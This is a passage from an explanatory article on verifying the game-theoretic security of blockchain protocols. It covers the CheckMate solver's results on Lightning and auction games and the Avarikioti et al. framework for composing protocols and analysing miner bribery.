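If Z3 finds no strategy that satisfies the property, different amounts of money may require different strategies. Z3 returns a set of conditions that cannot all be true. CheckMate uses this set to find a comparison that is still undecided, then repeats the search for each possible result of that comparison. The property holds only if it holds in every case.

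In the small game where Bob can punish Alice for publishing an old split, the program tests whether honest play is practical by comparing Bob's two responses. It considers separately the cases where *a* + *d* ≥ *f* is true and where it is false. Here *a* is Alice's rightful balance and *d* is what the old split adds to it. If the inequality holds, Bob punishes cheating, so Alice plays honestly. Otherwise, Bob ignores the old split and Alice gains *d* by publishing it. The program can return this course of play as a counterexample. It can also return *a* + *d* ≥ *f* as the weakest condition that would make honest play practical, which matches the hand proof.

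A counterexample to weak immunity shows which player loses money and which actions cause the loss, while a counterexample to collusion resilience shows which group gains and how it attacks. Sometimes no condition on the amounts can make a protocol secure, so its designers have to change the rules.

### What CheckMate found

Brugger and colleagues found weak immunity too strict for some protocols, because it rules out even the infinitesimal loss from waiting for one's money. They added a property called weaker immunity, which permits infinitesimal losses but no loss of actual money.

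In *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024), Rain, Brugger and colleagues rewrote the program and tested it on 15 games, five of which model blockchain protocols. The table shows how long the 2024 version took to check all four properties. The verdicts come from a later version, which also solved the full game of tic-tac-toe.

| Game | Players | Nodes | Time | Weakly immune | Weaker immune | Collusion resilient | Practical |
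|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a Lightning channel | 2 | 221 | 0.34 s | yes | yes | yes | together: yes; alone: no |
| Lightning payment through one intermediary | 3 | 21,688 | 6.8 s | no | yes | no | no |
| Unlocking phase with three intermediaries | 5 | 36,113 | 10.9 s | no | yes | no | yes |
| Auction | 4 | 92 | 0.11 s | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe without equivalent moves | 2 | 58,748 | 108 s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
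| Tic-tac-toe with all moves | 2 | 549,946 | over 1 hour | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The 2023 prototype needed almost eight minutes for the unlocking phase, which the new version checked in 11 seconds.

The verdicts on closing agree with the earlier hand proofs and, like them, depend on the constraints on balances and fees.

The unlocking phase is not collusion resilient because of the wormhole attack, which no restriction on the amounts would prevent, according to CheckMate's analysis. The payment through one intermediary must fail for another reason, because the wormhole attack requires two intermediaries to bypass another. In the auction, the auctioneer can collude with a bidder to ensure that the bidder gets the item.

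### Splitting one game into parts

A single formula for a whole game tree becomes unmanageable as the tree grows. Rain's 2025 dissertation presents two versions of CheckMate, one of which analyses a game in parts. *Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) explains why recording only "secure" or "not secure" for each part gives wrong answers.

In their example, a new company can stay out of a market, earning 0 and leaving a profit of *p* to an established company. If the new company enters, the established company can share the market, so that each earns *p*/2, or start a price war, in which each loses *a*. The intended behaviour is for the new company to stay out.

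This game is weakly immune, because the newcomer loses nothing by staying out and the established company can always share the market. But the part after the newcomer enters is not weakly immune, because a price war would hurt the newcomer. A program that recorded only this failure would wrongly report the whole game as insecure.

CheckMate therefore keeps more information about each part:

- For weak immunity, it records which players can protect themselves from a loss.
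- For collusion resilience, it records which groups cannot gain by deviating.
- For practicality, it records the utilities to which rational play can lead.

To check whether Alice is protected, for example, the program starts from the endpoints and accepts those where her utility is not negative. Where somebody else moves, every action must lead to a part in which she is protected. Where Alice moves after somebody has deviated, one such action is enough. Where she moves on the honest history, the honest action must be one that keeps her protected. Bocevska and colleagues prove that working upwards like this gives the correct result for the whole game. If a designer later changes one part, the program only has to recheck that part and the branching points above it.

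The solver now handles many small queries that each compare two utilities. Bocevska and colleagues report that checking whether the full game of tic-tac-toe is practical took 37 seconds, while the older method had not finished after eight hours. The program examined only 16 of the 21,688 nodes to show that the three-player payment is not weakly immune. But small queries are not always faster. Checking practicality for the joint closing of a channel took 38,220 solver calls and 2.1 seconds because the program split the cases inefficiently, while the older method took one call and 0.35 seconds.

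The largest test was the Lightning payment with four players, whose tree did not fit into the 200 GB of disk space available. The researchers generated the 1,440 subtrees for the unlocking phase separately, analysed each one and kept only the results. This left a tree of 1,836 nodes. The payment was weaker immune, but it was not weakly immune, collusion resilient or practical.

### When two sound protocols fail together

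The parts of a single tree fit together by construction. Separate protocols may interact in ways that neither designer considered.

Suppose Alice reports prices to a service that pays her 1 coin for an accurate report and nothing for a false one. She also holds a contract that pays her 5 coins if the reported price is high, and her only choice in it is whether to collect what she is owed. Alice has no reason to deviate in either protocol by itself. But if the true price is low and the contract relies on her report, a false report earns her 5 coins instead of 1.

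In their 2021 framework, Zappalà and colleagues proposed analyzing the parts of a protocol as separate games, then combining them by adding up each player's payoffs. If the parts are robust, so is their combination. Avarikioti and colleagues object that this assumes the parts are independent. In Lightning, for instance, Zappalà and colleagues treat HTLCs as independent as long as people publish their transactions on time, which leaves out people who strategically choose when to reveal a secret.

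### Applications, networks and blockchains

In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues describe a protocol with three connected games:

1. In the application game, users such as Alice and Bob decide which transactions to publish, when to publish them and what fees to offer.
2. In the network game, users and miners determine which miners see those transactions.
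3. In the blockchain game, miners decide which transactions to include and in what order.

The resulting order determines how much money everyone has. In this framework, a cross-layer game combines all three. An analyst can replace one model of mining with another without rewriting the application game.

The network game matters when miners can profit from seeing an order before it takes effect. Suppose a token costs 95 coins and a user offers to buy it for up to 100. A miner can buy first and push the price up to 100, let the user buy at that price, and then sell. The miner earns the 5 coins that the user would otherwise have saved. Users can choose which miners see their order, but Avarikioti and colleagues find that this doesn't protect them unless at least one miner can be trusted not to exploit the order.

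Most of the analysis assumes that all miners see every transaction immediately. An analyst can then work out how rational miners would respond to each set of transactions, and replace the transactions at the end of the application game with the resulting utilities. This turns the application into an ordinary game that existing software could solve.

Avarikioti and colleagues define incentive compatibility for a family of application games, each representing different circumstances, such as when Bob learns a secret. In every game, the prescribed profile σ must be a Nash equilibrium after the analyst deletes weakly dominated strategies, even if some participants form coalitions. As with collusion resilience, a coalition must not be able to raise its summed utility by deviating. A coalition can include several users but only one miner.

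This condition covers only incentives, so weak immunity is a separate requirement. Avarikioti and colleagues point out that a protocol could destroy half of everyone's money and still be incentive compatible, as long as no participant would do better by deviating.

### When security carries over

Suppose two protocols are each incentive compatible on the same blockchain. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that they remain so together under two conditions:

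- Nothing that people do in the first protocol affects which version of the second they play.
- Each participant's total utility is the sum of the utilities from the two protocols.

If σ₁ and σ₂ are the profiles in the two protocols, the second condition means that

*u*ₚ(σ₁, σ₂) = *u*ₚ(σ₁) + *u*ₚ(σ₂).

The proof is by contradiction. If a joint deviation raised somebody's total, it would raise at least one of the two terms. That person could then gain by deviating in the corresponding protocol alone, so that protocol would not be incentive compatible.

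Alice's false price report violates the first condition. Her payoffs still add up, but her report determines whether the contract pays 0 or 5 coins.

The second condition fails if, for example, Alice uses the same deposit of 10 coins to guarantee her behaviour in two protocols. Cheating in either one earns her 6 coins and costs her the deposit, so she would lose 4. But if she cheats in both at the same time, she earns 12 coins and loses the deposit only once, for a profit of 2. Adding the separate results would give a loss of 8.

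Avarikioti and colleagues expect utilities to be additive in realistic cases, because two applications with conflicting transactions are in effect one larger application. They leave the question of which blockchains satisfy this condition to future work. Limited block space could be a problem even without conflicting transactions, since a rush of claims from one application can raise fees for users of another.

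### Dependent contracts in Lightning

A routed payment also violates the first condition. Suppose Alice pays Carol through Bob, and Alice and Carol are colluding. Bob can claim Alice's money only after Carol reveals the secret, so her timing determines which version of the contract Alice and Bob play.

Avarikioti and colleagues give an example in which Bob's contract with Alice expires after 288 blocks and his contract with Carol after 144. Myopic miners have 2% of the computing power, and two other miners have 49% each. Bob is willing to spend up to one sixtieth of the payment on fees, and Carol up to a third.

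From about block 120, Alice may be able to bribe the two large miners to ignore Bob's claim. Carol offers higher fees and her deadline is sooner, so her claim is safe until block 124. She can wait until Bob's claim is vulnerable, then reveal the secret and collect Bob's money. If Alice then refuses to pay Bob, he has to publish his claim, and Alice can try to get the miners to censor it until she can take a refund.

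Her chance of success is less than 4%, because the bribe fails if a myopic miner finds any of the remaining 160 or so blocks. But even a small chance makes the deviation attractive if a failed bribe costs nothing. The usual rule that Bob's deadline with Carol must come first is not enough to protect him, but he can offer higher fees or insist on a later deadline in his contract with Alice.

An HTLC does not fully satisfy the definition of incentive compatibility by itself, so this example isn't a strict counterexample to the theorem with one condition removed. If Bob learns the secret too close to the deadline, Alice may try to censor his claim even when no other contract is involved. The example shows how connecting contracts lets somebody create that situation deliberately. The framework also reproduces the wormhole attack by letting the secret skip one of three connected contracts.

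### What the verdicts leave unchecked

A solver proves that a property holds in the game it is given, but does not check whether that game models the protocol faithfully. The game trees for Lightning assume honest miners, so CheckMate's results on those trees cannot rule out timelock bribing. A result for four players may not hold for a payment with ten. Bocevska (2025) notes in a thesis that existing tools could not handle outside influences such as exchange rates, a limitation that led to the conditional actions described earlier.

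Rain distinguishes the security of a protocol's incentives from that of its cryptography and its code. A program can be designed with sound incentives and still contain an arithmetic overflow that lets a thief create a huge balance.

CheckMate also inherits the loophole in the definition of security, which allows different strategies to prove practicality and collusion resilience.

The application games in the framework by Avarikioti and colleagues cannot include decisions that depend on what has appeared on the blockchain. If Alice publishes two conflicting transactions, for example, Bob has to guess in the model which one miners will include, although in reality he could wait to find out.

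The framework also assumes that miners have exactly one optimal strategy profile for every set of transactions, which Avarikioti and colleagues call a strong assumption. If miners could rationally either accept or refuse a bribe, depending on what they expect from one another, Bob's utility would have two possible values, and the analyst would have to choose one before applying the theorem.

Finally, the framework does not allow miners to collude with one another. An analyst can represent two colluding miners as one larger miner, but has to redo the calculation. If the two miners with 49% each colluded, the smallest bribe that could tempt them over 144 blocks would fall from about 36 times Bob's fee to about 18 times. With 98% of the computing power, they could also rewrite the blockchain, which this model of mining does not include.
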